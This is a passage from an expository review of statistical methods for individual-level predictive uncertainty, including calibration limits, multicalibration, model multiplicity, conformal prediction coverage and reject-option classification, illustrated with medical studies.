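Narrow intervals become possible when inputs repeat. A questionnaire with ten yes-or-no questions has only 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a large hospital could collect many patients for each common one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) contrasts this easy case with the impossible one, which it connects to a parallel theorem about prediction sets. Lee and Barber studied the cases in between in *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) and found that intervals can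 shrink towards zero width only if the effective number of different inputs is smaller than the square of the sample size. With 10,000 patients the limit is 100 million, which is plenty for most questionnaires but far below the number of possible scans.

In *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) prove a related result about predicting a number, such as months of survival. Their forecaster gives each patient a probability distribution over possible outcomes. The forecaster is individually calibrated if every patient's outcome has a 50% chance of falling below her predicted median, a 90% chance below her predicted 90th percentile, and so on.

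In their Proposition 1, Zhao and colleagues assume that no single input has a positive probability and that the forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same input. They show that if such a forecaster passes a test with some probability, there is always another possible world in which it passes with at least that probability, even though its error is at least 0.25 for practically every patient, on a scale where the worst possible error is 0.5. A guarantee of individual calibration would itself work as a test, so no training method can provide one in general.

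Liu, Cai and Li (2023) dispute the scope of this result in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*. They object that the proof relies on a case where each patient's outcome is discrete, whereas the definition of individual calibration makes sense only for continuous outcomes. That is a fair criticism of the proposition, but it does not exempt classifiers, whose labels are always discrete and to which the theorems of Gao and Barber apply directly.

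### Smoothness and random forecasts

These theorems concern guarantees that hold without assumptions about how inputs relate to outcomes. The traditional way around them is to assume smoothness, which means that similar inputs have similar probabilities. This excludes the second imaginary world, where patients with nearly identical scans could have opposite fates. Similar patients can then stand in for repeated observations of the same patient.

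Liu and colleagues apply this assumption to numerical outcomes. They assume that a small change in the input moves each percentile of the outcome by at most a fixed multiple of that change, and they estimate the percentiles for a new case from the outcomes of nearby cases. The typical error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. Without the assumption, the error can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

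The rate is discouraging for deep learning. Halving the error takes 2^(d+2) times as many cases, where d is the number of features. That is 8 times as many with one feature and 4,096 times as many with ten. For the 512 features of the small image network described earlier, the multiplier is a 155-digit number.

Zhao and colleagues add that smoothness is usually hard to verify. It is plausible when the inputs are a few measurements such as age and tumour size, since a patient of 61 probably resembles one of 62. It is much less plausible for raw images, because two scans may differ only in the few pixels that show a tumour.

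Zhao and colleagues propose making the forecasts partly random. Suppose a patient will live for exactly 20 months, although nobody knows it. A fixed forecast with a median of 24 months is always too high for her. A random forecast could have a median above 20 months half the time and below it the other half, so her outcome would fall below the median half the time, as it should. A developer can check a version of this property with only one outcome per patient, because the randomness comes from the forecaster.

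In a test on neighbourhood crime rates, this training improved calibration for the worst-calibrated fifth of cases but made the forecasts less precise. Zhao and colleagues also simulated a bank that lends according to its forecasts of creditworthiness. Random forecasts earned the bank more when customers exploited its mistakes, but less when customers applied at random.

Randomizing forecasts may therefore protect an institution against people who exploit its errors, but it does little for a patient with one decision to make. If she asked twice, she could get two different forecasts. Averaging many forecasts would remove the randomness, but it would also remove the individual calibration.

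### The reference class problem

An estimate of one person's risk, like Angelina Jolie's 87%, depends on the group chosen for comparison. Roth and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose insurer wants to know the probability that she will die within a year. The insurer could use the death rate among women of her age, or only among those with high blood pressure, or it could narrow the group further by weight, job and marital status. Using everything known about Alice would leave a group containing only her. Philosophers call the comparison group a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem.

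Multicalibration is a way to avoid choosing just one group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018. It requires the scores to be calibrated within every group on a long list, and the groups may overlap:

P(y = 1 | f(x) = v, x in group g) = v, for every score v and every group g on the list

Alice's score then has to be consistent with the records for women, people with high blood pressure, people in her job, and any listed combination of these groups.

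Training algorithms achieve this by repeatedly finding a group whose scores are too high or too low on average and shifting those scores by the average gap. If the group makes up a share μ of all cases and the gap is Δ, the correction lowers the Brier score by μΔ². In the scanner example, each scanner accounts for half of the cases and each gap is 0.1. The two corrections change the scores to 1.0 and 0.8 and together lower the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.08.

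Multicalibration improves scores for individuals because it removes errors that an overall average would hide. It works only for groups that someone has listed, that the algorithm can recognise from the input, and that are large enough to measure. If neither the files nor the image shows which scanner was used, multicalibration cannot correct errors specific to that scanner. Gopalan and Hu note that the available data and computing power limit which groups a developer can include.

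Multicalibration does not produce a unique probability for each individual either. Roth and colleagues point out that two models can both be calibrated on a large collection of groups and still give many individuals very different scores.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) defines predictive multiplicity as variation in the predictions of models that meet the same standard of accuracy. The set of all models of a given type whose loss is below a chosen limit is often called the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A hospital normally uses one model from this set, so a patient does not learn what the others would have predicted for her.

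*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much choices of method and data matter for 100 patients with ovarian tumours. The models estimated the risk of cancer from six facts, including the patient's age, the size of the tumour and the level of a blood marker. The researchers varied the statistical method in 33 ways, the handling of measurements and missing data in 6 ways, and the hospital that supplied the training data in 3 ways. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples, which gave 59,400 models for each size of training set.

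The models performed well on average, giving a patient with cancer a higher risk estimate than a patient without it about 92% of the time. The estimates for individual patients were much less stable. When models differed only in their random sample of 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned 0.04 on average. When the method, measurements and hospital also varied, this range averaged 0.39 and reached 0.99 for the worst-affected patient, almost the whole scale from 0 to 1.

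More training data hardly reduced the disagreement about treatment. With a risk threshold of 0.1 for surgery, 12% of the models trained on 400 patients disagreed with the majority about an average patient, compared with 11% of those trained on 10,000.

Some of this spread came from differences between patients in Leuven, Rome and Malmö, so not all of it is predictive multiplicity in the strict sense. The larger training samples were also synthetic, generated from data on about 1,000 real patients. But every model used the same six facts, and varying those would probably have increased the spread. None of the models was a deep network, but developing a deep network involves at least as many choices.

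Barreñada and colleagues still consider such models worth using, because a model that improves results over many patients can justify a policy. They conclude that its output should inform a doctor's decision but not determine it.

### Using disagreement to correct the models

Roth and colleagues show that large disagreements between models need not persist. Their procedure, Reconcile, starts with two models and a set of new labelled cases that neither model used in training. It works as follows:

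1. Find the cases where the two scores differ by more than a chosen amount ε.
2. Divide them into those where the first model's score is higher and those where the second's is higher.
3. In each group, compare each model's average score with the actual frequency.
4. Take the model and group with the largest error, weighted by group size, and shift that model's scores in that group by the gap.
5. Repeat until the models disagree by more than ε on less than a chosen share α of cases.

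Suppose two models score 1,000 patients and disagree about 200 of them. The first model gives each of these 200 patients a risk of 0.30, and the second gives each a risk of 0.10. If 52 of the 200 turn out to have the disease, the observed frequency is 0.26. The second model's score is further from that frequency, so the procedure raises its scores for these patients by 0.16. The two models then differ by 0.04 on these patients, and the second model's Brier score over all 1,000 patients falls by 0.2 × 0.16², or about 0.005.

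The method works because when two models' averages differ by at least ε, at least one of them must be off from the actual frequency by at least ε/2. Each correction lowers one model's Brier score by at least αε²/16, so the process must end. Therefore, if two equally accurate models disagree about many people, that is evidence that a more accurate model exists. Developers often miss it because they search only among models of one type, and the corrected model may be of another type.

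Behzad and colleagues tested Reconcile on five datasets, including records of criminal defendants and credit applicants. Disagreement between the models in each pair fell quickly until their predictions were almost identical. When several models were reconciled in sequence, the final model was accurate for a sufficiently large minority group as long as one of the original models was. All five datasets are tables of facts about people or places, so the results may not apply to images.

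The theoretical guarantee can also require a lot of data. If a hospital wants the two models to differ by more than 0.1 on at most 10% of cases, the bound of Roth and colleagues requires around 800,000 new cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They describe this requirement as remarkably small because it does not grow with the complexity of the models. Few hospitals have that many labelled scans of one kind, but the bound covers the worst case, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

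As Roth and colleagues stress, agreement between two models also does not show that their probabilities are correct. In the example with 200 patients, both models end up close to the frequency of 0.26, but 52 of those patients may have been certain to have the disease and the other 148 certain not to.

Even when the models agree on 99% of people, a given person may be in the other 1%. Roth and colleagues call such a person Kasey and admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. But people in his position are rare, so an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever score favours the person. This is probably the most practical help the procedure offers an individual. Disagreement between models can also be used more widely to audit single outputs.

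Roth and colleagues also propose a model that outsiders can challenge. Anyone may name a group of people for whom they think the scores are wrong on average. If the group is large enough and the data confirm the error, the model changes. A defence lawyer could challenge a risk score by naming a type of defendant for whom she thinks scores are too high on average, but she could not challenge it for her client alone, because a group of one is too small for the error to be measured.

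### Does a single case have a probability?

Most of the theorems above assume that every input has a true probability that nobody can observe directly. Gopalan and Hu, for example, model nature as a process that produces outcomes according to probabilities, and describe prediction as an attempt to approximate those probabilities. Some philosophers, such as Karl Popper, have gone further and held that probabilities are physical properties of the world, like mass or charge. On this view, a calibrated score can be wrong about a patient even if no test could show it.

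Höltgen argues instead that people construct every probability with a prediction method. Someone decides which facts to use, and a formula, table or computer model turns them into a number. Even casino odds depend on such choices. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette results better than the standard odds, because it used information that other gamblers ignored. Barreñada and colleagues similarly write that truly individual risks do not exist in medicine, since every patient belongs to an unlimited number of groups.

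The two views lead to different advice when calibrated methods disagree. If a true probability exists, at least one method must be wrong, and looking for the error makes sense. For Höltgen, the reference class problem is not really a problem, because a user can choose the method that is likely to be calibrated on the cases she cares about. This advice gives a patient who cares only about her own case little reason to prefer one method's probability to another's.

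Roth and colleagues do not take sides. Their procedure works even if the world is deterministic and every true probability is 0 or 1, and they suggest that agreement between people who share the same data provides a kind of objectivity. Staying neutral seems most useful in practice, because both views accept that outcome data cannot single out one correct probability for a patient, and a doctor can look for errors and disagreements without deciding what probability is.

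### Facing one decision

A calibrated score can still guide someone who has no other information. The 25% threshold for taking an umbrella, described earlier, is one case of a general rule. Gao and colleagues prove that if a false alarm carries a loss of a and a missed case a loss of b, acting when the score is at least a/(a + b) gives the lowest average loss of any rule based on the score alone. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the threshold is 0.1, the same as in the ovarian study. But a patient who also knows that her image came from the old scanner can do better by using that fact.

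Höltgen accepts that we cannot expect calibration over a small set of serious decisions, such as choosing a breast cancer treatment. But he argues that a method's good record still gives some reason to believe a single prediction.

Zhao and Ermon (2021), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, offer a guarantee about the result of a decision instead of the probability. In their example, Alice gains $10 if a medical product works for her and loses $2 if it does not. A forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so she expects to gain $4, but she doubts the forecast. She therefore makes a bet with the forecaster in which she pays $6 if the product works and receives $6 if it fails, leaving her with $4 either way.

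The bet is fair if the forecaster's probability is correct. If the true chance is only 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average. Across many customers, however, the forecaster can adjust its forecasts in response to past losses. Zhao and Ermon prove that its average loss then shrinks towards zero, even if some customers try to exploit it.

This is the only one of the proposals that gives one person a firm guarantee without requiring her forecast to be correct. It works only if someone is willing to take the other side of the bet and money can make up for the loss. Zhao and Ermon demonstrated it with flight delays, where both conditions are realistic. The same scheme could pay a patient whose tumour went undetected, but money would not make up for the harm to her health.

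## What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed in the late 1990s, replaces the single predicted class with a prediction set, a list of classes such as "ordinary mole or melanoma". A long list indicates an uncertain prediction. The user chooses a level of coverage, say 90%, and the method guarantees that, on average, the sets contain the true class at least that often. No method can guarantee that 0.94 is the right probability for one patient.

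The guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate or badly calibrated the classifier is. But it is an average, so its value to a patient depends on what it averages over.

### From scores to sets

Split conformal prediction is the usual version for deep networks because it requires training the network only once. Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled calibration cases and wants 90% coverage. It proceeds as follows:

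1. Run the network on each calibration case and compute a nonconformity score, which is high when the true class looks like a poor fit. A common choice is 1 minus the softmax score of the true class, so a scan whose true class gets 0.94 has a nonconformity score of 0.06.
2. Sort the 99 nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the threshold.
3. For a new scan, compute a nonconformity score for every possible class, and list each class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

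If the threshold is 0.72, the list includes every class with a softmax score of at least 0.28. A scan with scores of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 gets a list of one class, and a scan with scores of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 gets a list of two. With a threshold of 0.40, a class would need a softmax score of at least 0.60, so the second scan would get an empty list, which counts as a miss.

For n calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

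k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is exactly 90. If k is larger than n, there is no kth score, so the set has to list every class. This happens with fewer than 9 calibration cases at 90% coverage and fewer than 19 at 95%.

The proof uses 100 scores: the 99 calibration scores and the new scan's nonconformity score for its true class. If the new score is equally likely to take any place in the order, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, it does not exceed the threshold, so the list includes the true class.

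This argument doesn't depend on the network's quality. A network with random weights would also reach 90% coverage, but its lists would include almost every class.

### Exchangeability

The proof requires that the new score be equally likely to take any place in the order. This follows if the scores are exchangeable, which Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, define to mean that shuffling all the scores, old and new, doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Independent random draws from one population are always exchangeable.

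If a new scanner produces images that the network classifies poorly, the true class will tend to get a low softmax score. The new image's nonconformity score will then usually be among the largest, and its chance of being among the 90 smallest could be far below 90%.

As with recalibration, the calibration cases have to be separate from the training cases. The network fits its training cases unusually well, so a threshold based on them would make the lists for new patients too short.

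### Coverage after a single calibration

In symbols, the guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is the new input, Y is its true class and C(X) is the prediction set. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. The probability describes repetitions of the whole procedure, with a fresh calibration set and a fresh patient each time. A hospital normally calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of patients, so an unlucky calibration set affects all of them.

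In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured how coverage varies when the calibration set is small. They trained a classifier on 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue in nine classes, then calibrated it many times with small sets of other images, aiming for 90% coverage. Average coverage was above 90%, as the theorem guarantees. But with 10 calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. With 200 cases, none did.

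Theory predicts a figure close to 19%. With 10 calibration cases, k is 9.9 rounded up to 10, so the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage is the share of all patients whose true-class scores are at or below that threshold. It falls below 85% only if all ten calibration scores come from the lowest 85% of scores in the population, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a binomial formula for any number of cases, which is exact when no two scores tie. For a target of 90%, it gives these results:

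| Calibration cases | Threshold | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | largest score | 90.9% | 20% |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 90.2% | 11% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 90.0% | 6% |
| 200 | 181st smallest | 90.0% | 1.5% |

A hospital can reduce the risk of coverage below 90% by choosing a higher threshold. With 99 calibration cases, the usual threshold is the 90th smallest score, and coverage is below 90% in 46% of calibrations. Using the 95th smallest score reduces this to 2.5% but makes the lists longer. With only 10 cases, even the largest score leaves coverage below 90% in about 35% of calibrations.

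Kladny and colleagues consider these stricter guarantees useful only with very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for a hospital that has 100 or 200 cases and can accept longer lists. But their warning is justified for rare diseases, where a developer may have ten cases and a theorem that appears to imply ten are enough.

Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu reduce the variation with full conformal prediction, which doesn't split the data but uses every labelled case both to fit the classifier and to set the threshold. For each new image, the procedure tries every class, refits the classifier with the image given that label, and keeps the label if the image then fits about as well as the other cases. With 1,000 classes, this means 1,000 refits per image, which is why developers of image classifiers have avoided full conformal prediction.

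Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu first discard unlikely classes with a faster conformal step, then refit only a simple final layer on top of a pretrained network. If the first step misses the true class at most 0.5% of the time and the second at most 9.5%, together they miss it at most 10% of the time. On ImageNet, the extra computation took about 30 milliseconds per image, and coverage varied less between calibration sets than with the split method.

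### Why coverage for each patient is out of reach

Averaging over patients is harder to avoid. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her predicted ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25, as long as the older patients made up the difference. A 24-year-old would want conditional coverage, which means coverage for each individual input:

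P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every x

Vovk proved that if inputs never repeat, no method can guarantee coverage of 1 − α for each individual input, in every possible population, without producing almost useless sets. In classification, such a method would have to include each class, right or wrong, with a probability of at least 1 − α. With nine tissue types and 90% coverage, its sets would contain at least 8.1 types on average. Lei and Wasserman proved a similar result for numerical predictions in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012).

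This argument is similar to the earlier one about two worlds with the same data. An image that shows an ordinary mole in one world, along with any almost identical image, could show a melanoma in the other. The labelled data almost certainly include no such image, so the method would produce the same set in both worlds. That set must therefore include "melanoma" at least 90% of the time, and the same goes for every other class.

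A program could meet the 90% coverage requirement without using any information about the patient, by listing every class in a random 90% of cases and no class in the rest.

Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. A crude way to achieve this is to run ordinary conformal prediction at 99.5% coverage. The prediction sets then miss the true label for at most 0.5% of all patients. Even if all those patients were in one subgroup that made up a tenth of the population, the miss rate there would be at most 5%.

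Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better for numerical predictions, because "every subgroup" includes arbitrary collections of patients, such as only those for whom the sets do badly. Guarantees are therefore practical only when someone specifies the groups in advance.

### Coverage by class and by group

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) show in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that coverage can meet its target on average but fall short for most classes. They trained networks to sort images of skin lesions into seven classes and calibrated them with 500 images. Overall coverage met the target, but it was higher than the target for ordinary moles, a common class, and lower for the other six classes, including melanoma. The average therefore overstated the chance that the list for a patient with melanoma would include her disease.

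Vovk proves that the guarantee holds within each class if the developer sets a separate threshold for each one. For melanoma, the developer sorts the melanoma cases in the calibration set by nonconformity score, takes a threshold from them alone, and uses it to decide whether "melanoma" goes on a new patient's list. At least 90% of melanomas will then have "melanoma" on the list. The same method works for groups of patients, such as men and women, or for images from two scanners.

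Guaranteeing coverage for each class or group requires separate calibration cases for each one. A hospital that wants 95% coverage for every combination of seven diseases, two sexes and three age bands has 42 combinations, and each needs at least 19 cases before the lists of possible diagnoses can exclude anything. Mehrtens and colleagues doubt that such data will exist for rare conditions. Where the data do exist, they suggest that using them to train the classifier might help more than using them for calibration.

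Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, found this problem in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Their two deep learning models predict measurements such as levels of the proteins amyloid and tau up to four years ahead. The output for each measurement is a range of values instead of a list of classes, but they choose the threshold the same way. The data came from two research cohorts of 400 and 658 people. For each of nine attributes, including genetic risk, age and symptom severity, the researchers picked the subgroup to check, normally the one at highest risk, before looking at coverage.

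With standard methods, coverage for these subgroups fell more than one percentage point below the target in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target. According to the abstract, all 57 shortfalls came from using one threshold for everyone. But in the detailed results, that method failed in 44% of cases, while using separate thresholds for each subgroup failed in 71%.

The two methods fail for different reasons. A single threshold is too low for a subgroup whose measurements are unusually hard to predict, and more data will not change that. Separate thresholds solve this problem but leave few calibration cases for each subgroup. With so few cases, the range should strictly be infinitely wide. Zhong and colleagues instead used the largest available score, as a clinic probably would, which gives average coverage of only n/(n + 1) with n cases. In one cohort, coverage was 58% against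 a target of 95% for people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

Zhong and colleagues removed most of the coverage shortfall by reusing data. They split the patients into ten parts, trained a model for each part on the other nine, and pooled the scores, which raised the typical subgroup from about 17 calibration visits to 78. They also kept every subgroup's threshold at or above the general one. For patients with severe symptoms, coverage rose from 73% with separate thresholds alone to the target of 95%, with ranges 1.6 times as wide as those from a single pooled threshold. Coverage stayed near 91% for patients with both severe symptoms and APOE4, a group with only about 12 patients in a typical calibration set.

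### Guarantees without named groups

Other methods try to improve coverage for difficult patients without anyone having to identify them first. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) averages the miss rate over similar patients and, in its main version, limits the root mean square of these local rates, which penalises large values more than an ordinary average does. If the local rates average 10%, up to 20% of patients could be in neighbourhoods where the sets miss half the time, compared with at most 4% if the root mean square is 10%.

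This guarantee is exact and needs no assumptions beyond random sampling, but results can still be poor in a few neighbourhoods. Lee and Ren tested it only on simulated data and measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish, so its value for medical images is unknown.

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) reports that the more confident an image classifier was in a wrong answer, the less likely the prediction set was to contain the right class. A network that gives 0.99 to the wrong class leaves at most 0.01 for the right one, so the set will usually contain only the wrong class. Conformal prediction therefore protects least against confident errors, which also pass a confidence threshold.

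To find such cases, they compute a trust score from distances between inputs:

trust = (distance to the nearest training case of any other class) / (distance to the nearest training case of the predicted class)

If a network predicts "benign" for a scan that is 2 units from the nearest benign training case and 1 unit from the nearest malignant one, the trust score is 0.5, which suggests that the prediction may be wrong. The threshold for the prediction set varies with both confidence and trust, so it can be higher when the prediction is suspect.

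On ImageNet, grouping images by confidence and trust reduced the average gap between actual and intended coverage from 6.4 to 4.4 percentage points, but increased the average set from 4.3 classes to 22.4. On another collection of photographs, with very unequal class sizes, it reduced the gap from 5.6 points to 1.7 and made the sets smaller. The result was weaker for photographs of 114 skin conditions. The lowest coverage for any skin type rose only from 86% to 87%, which is within the margin of error, and the sets contained about 30 conditions, too many to be of much use to a dermatologist.

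### New hospitals and new patients

Mehrtens and colleagues also tested conformal prediction on finding tumour tissue in lymph node slides from five clinics. They trained networks on images from three. On new images from those three clinics, accuracy was 97.6% and the prediction sets reached the target coverage. On images from the other two, coverage fell below the target.

Coverage also fell short on familiar images when the researchers changed only the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue. Coverage differs between classes, so the average drops when a class with low coverage becomes more common. A hospital that knows its own disease rates can weight the calibration cases to match them. After recalibration with 1,000 images from the two new clinics, coverage there returned to the target, but each new clinic would need its own labelled images.

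Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, reports a far larger failure with models for chronic kidney disease. None of the five models, which included logistic regression and random forests, was a deep network. All five used 24 facts about each patient. Eniolade trained them on records from a hospital in Vellore, India, and used 60 patients to calibrate the prediction sets for 90% coverage. On 61 other patients from the same hospital, coverage ranged from 80% to 98%. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, it ranged from 21% to 25%.

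Eniolade attributes the 80% result to logistic regression's poorly calibrated scores. But the guarantee does not depend on good scores, and with so few patients, chance could explain the shortfall. The collapse in Boston had clearer causes. The share of patients with the disease fell from 62.5% to 23.7%, and 7 of the 24 facts were missing, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore. He calls the comparison a stress test, and the mismatch was so severe that the result is weak evidence of how much coverage a deep network would lose at an ordinary new hospital.

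The sizes of the prediction sets are more worrying. One model's sets contained a single class for 99% of the Boston patients, but only 25% of its sets included the correct class. A doctor who took a small set as a sign of certainty would have had no warning that the model was usually wrong. This can happen with deep networks as well as simple models, because both can be confident about unfamiliar inputs.

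### Two classes and single-class sets

Many medical questions have only two answers, such as benign or malignant. The possible sets are then "benign", "malignant", both, or neither. A set with both classes always contains the correct answer, but a doctor learns from it only that the classifier could not rule out either one. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin classes into benign and malignant, most of the sets contained both kinds.

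Two systems with 90% coverage can also differ greatly in usefulness. For example, one might give 80% of patients only the correct class, 10% both classes, and 10% only the wrong class. Another might give 90% of patients both classes and 10% only the wrong class, so that whenever it gives a single class, that class is wrong.

An earlier study of prostate cancer shows why it is nevertheless tempting to trust single-class sets. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) trained networks on prostate biopsies from a Swedish screening trial. On 794 biopsies from other men in the trial, the system alone made 14 errors, 10 of them missed cancers. The researchers then applied conformal prediction at a 99.9% confidence level, with a separate threshold for each class, and flagged every biopsy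 with an uncertain set for a pathologist to review. Only one error remained, a missed cancer, with 175 biopsies (22%) flagged.

They also tested 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, such as rare cancers and harmless growths that look like cancer. Errors fell from 44 to 3, but the system flagged 143 biopsies, or 80%.

These results are impressive, but the theorem did not guarantee the 99.9% level. With separate thresholds for each class, that guarantee requires at least 999 calibration cases per class. The study had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer, enough to guarantee average coverage of about 99.8% and 99.7%, respectively. The 837 biopsies came from 123 men, and samples from one man probably resemble each other, so they carried less information than 837 independent cases.

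The error rate exceeded the chosen level on slides from another scanner or laboratory. Olsson and colleagues found that a statistical test could detect the difference with 10 to 49 slides, depending on the source. They therefore propose that laboratories use conformal prediction to detect when they need to recalibrate.

Mehrtens and colleagues object to treating single-class sets as reliable answers, a practice they find in this study and others. Coverage is an average over sets of every size, and sets containing both classes raise it because they always include the correct one. On unusual tissue, the system gave a single class for only 36 of the 179 biopsies, and 3 of those answers were wrong. The error rate was 2% over all 179 biopsies but 8% among the single-class answers, which a pathologist would have accepted. Two of the three errors were on biopsies of Cowper's glands, which are harmless,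 and the system gave no correct single-class answer for that tissue.

On familiar biopsies, only 1 of the 619 single-class answers was wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues acknowledge that such answers are usually more accurate than the rest, but they attribute this to the network's confidence, which a hospital could use directly. They recommend selective classification for hospitals that want to limit errors among the answers they accept, because its threshold can come with a guarantee for those specific answers.

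## Does refusing uncertain cases remove the errors?

Refusing uncertain cases removes errors that have low confidence scores but leaves the confident errors in place. The benefit therefore depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Refusal also adds work, because someone else has to decide the refused cases.

Chi-Keung Chow proposed the option to refuse in 1957, for character recognition. Researchers now call a classifier with this option a selective classifier. It scores each prediction, usually by the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and answers if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it refers the case to a person. If a clinic's system answers 800 of 1,000 scans and gets 16 of those 800 wrong, its acceptance rate is 80% and its error rate among accepted cases is 2%.

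*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes refusing a case because it is ambiguous from refusing it because it is novel. A confidence threshold works best for ambiguous cases. Novel cases usually need a separate test, since a network can be confident about inputs unlike any in its training data.

### Chow's threshold

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best possible rule for refusing. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100, a referral costs 5 and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it costs 100 × (1 − p) on average. That is less than the cost of a referral only if p is above 0.95. In general, the classifier should answer when

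p > 1 − (cost of a referral / cost of an error)

If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, the classifier should refuse any case where its preferred answer has less than a 0.8 probability of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to point out that the exact probability is often unnecessary, because the rule accepts an answer at 0.88 just as it does at 0.96. If a referral is at least half as bad as an error, a two-class classifier should never refuse, because its preferred answer always has at least an even chance of being right.

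The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose we assign a loss of 90 to a missed cancer, 10 to a false alarm and 5 to a referral. For a patient whose probability of cancer is p, the average loss is 90p for answering "healthy" and 10 × (1 − p) for answering "cancer". The system should answer "healthy" when p is below about 0.056 and "cancer" when it is above 0.5, and refer everyone in between. Without the option to refer, the best cutoff would be 0.1, as in the earlier example with the same 9-to-1 ratio of losses.

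Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities and known costs. The costs are often hard to state, because an error may harm a patient while a referral takes up a doctor's time. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare the rule with two alternatives that don't require a cost for referrals. A hospital can set a maximum error rate for accepted cases and accept as many cases as possible, or it can fix the acceptance rate and make as few errors as possible.

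They prove that all three problems have the same kind of solution, which is to accept the cases with the lowest expected loss, up to some cutoff. For the two alternatives, the scores only have to put the cases in the right order, even if they aren't correct probabilities. The hospital can then find the cutoff from labelled data.

### The perfect-ordering limit

If every right answer outscored every wrong one, a classifier that is 90% accurate could answer 90% of cases without a single error. To answer 95% of cases, it would have to include 50 wrong answers per 1,000 scans along with the 900 right ones, so its accuracy would be 900/950, or 94.7%. For a classifier with overall accuracy a and acceptance rate c, the highest possible accuracy among accepted cases is

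1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

Of the three invented classifiers from the first section, all 90% accurate, only Classifier C reaches this limit. When each accepts 80% of cases, C gets none of its accepted cases wrong, B gets 2% wrong, and A still gets 10% wrong. A doesn't improve because it gives every case the same score, so the cases it refuses are chosen at random.

The limit assumes that something in the input reveals which answers are wrong. In the earlier hypothetical case where every patient had a 70% chance of disease, the answer "disease" would be right 70% of the time whatever share of cases was accepted, and no score for choosing which cases to refuse could improve on that.

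### Why real classifiers fall short

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance from this limit the selective classification gap. They derive an upper bound on it with five terms:

gap ≤ label noise + model limits + ranking error + sampling noise + shift and imperfect training

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on 1,000 scans, and it accepts 800 of them and gets 40 of those wrong, an error rate of 5%. The lowest possible error rate when accepting 800 scans is zero, because all 100 of the classifier's errors could have been among the 200 scans it refused. The classifier is therefore 5 percentage points above the lowest possible error rate.

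Label noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted cases, because the input does not fully determine the label. If that classifier got 16 of the 800 wrong, this term would be 2 percentage points. Repeated labelling can correct careless labels, but it does not remove the errors caused by ambiguous scans.

The model-limits term covers the errors that the best possible classifier would have avoided. Here they are the other 24, or 3 points. Rabanser and Papernot suggest a larger network, or one trained to imitate a larger one. (Their printed formula for this term would also penalise correct answers for one of the two classes, so their description in words is the better guide.)

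Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. If the 800 accepted answers include 40 errors, but the 800 with the highest true chance of being right would have included only 12, the ranking error is 28/800, or 3.5 percentage points. Reducing it requires a score that orders the cases better.

Sampling noise arises because developers measure the gap on a limited number of test cases. The noise shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many cases. The last term covers both training that did not reach the best weights and differences between the training data and the cases the classifier is used on.

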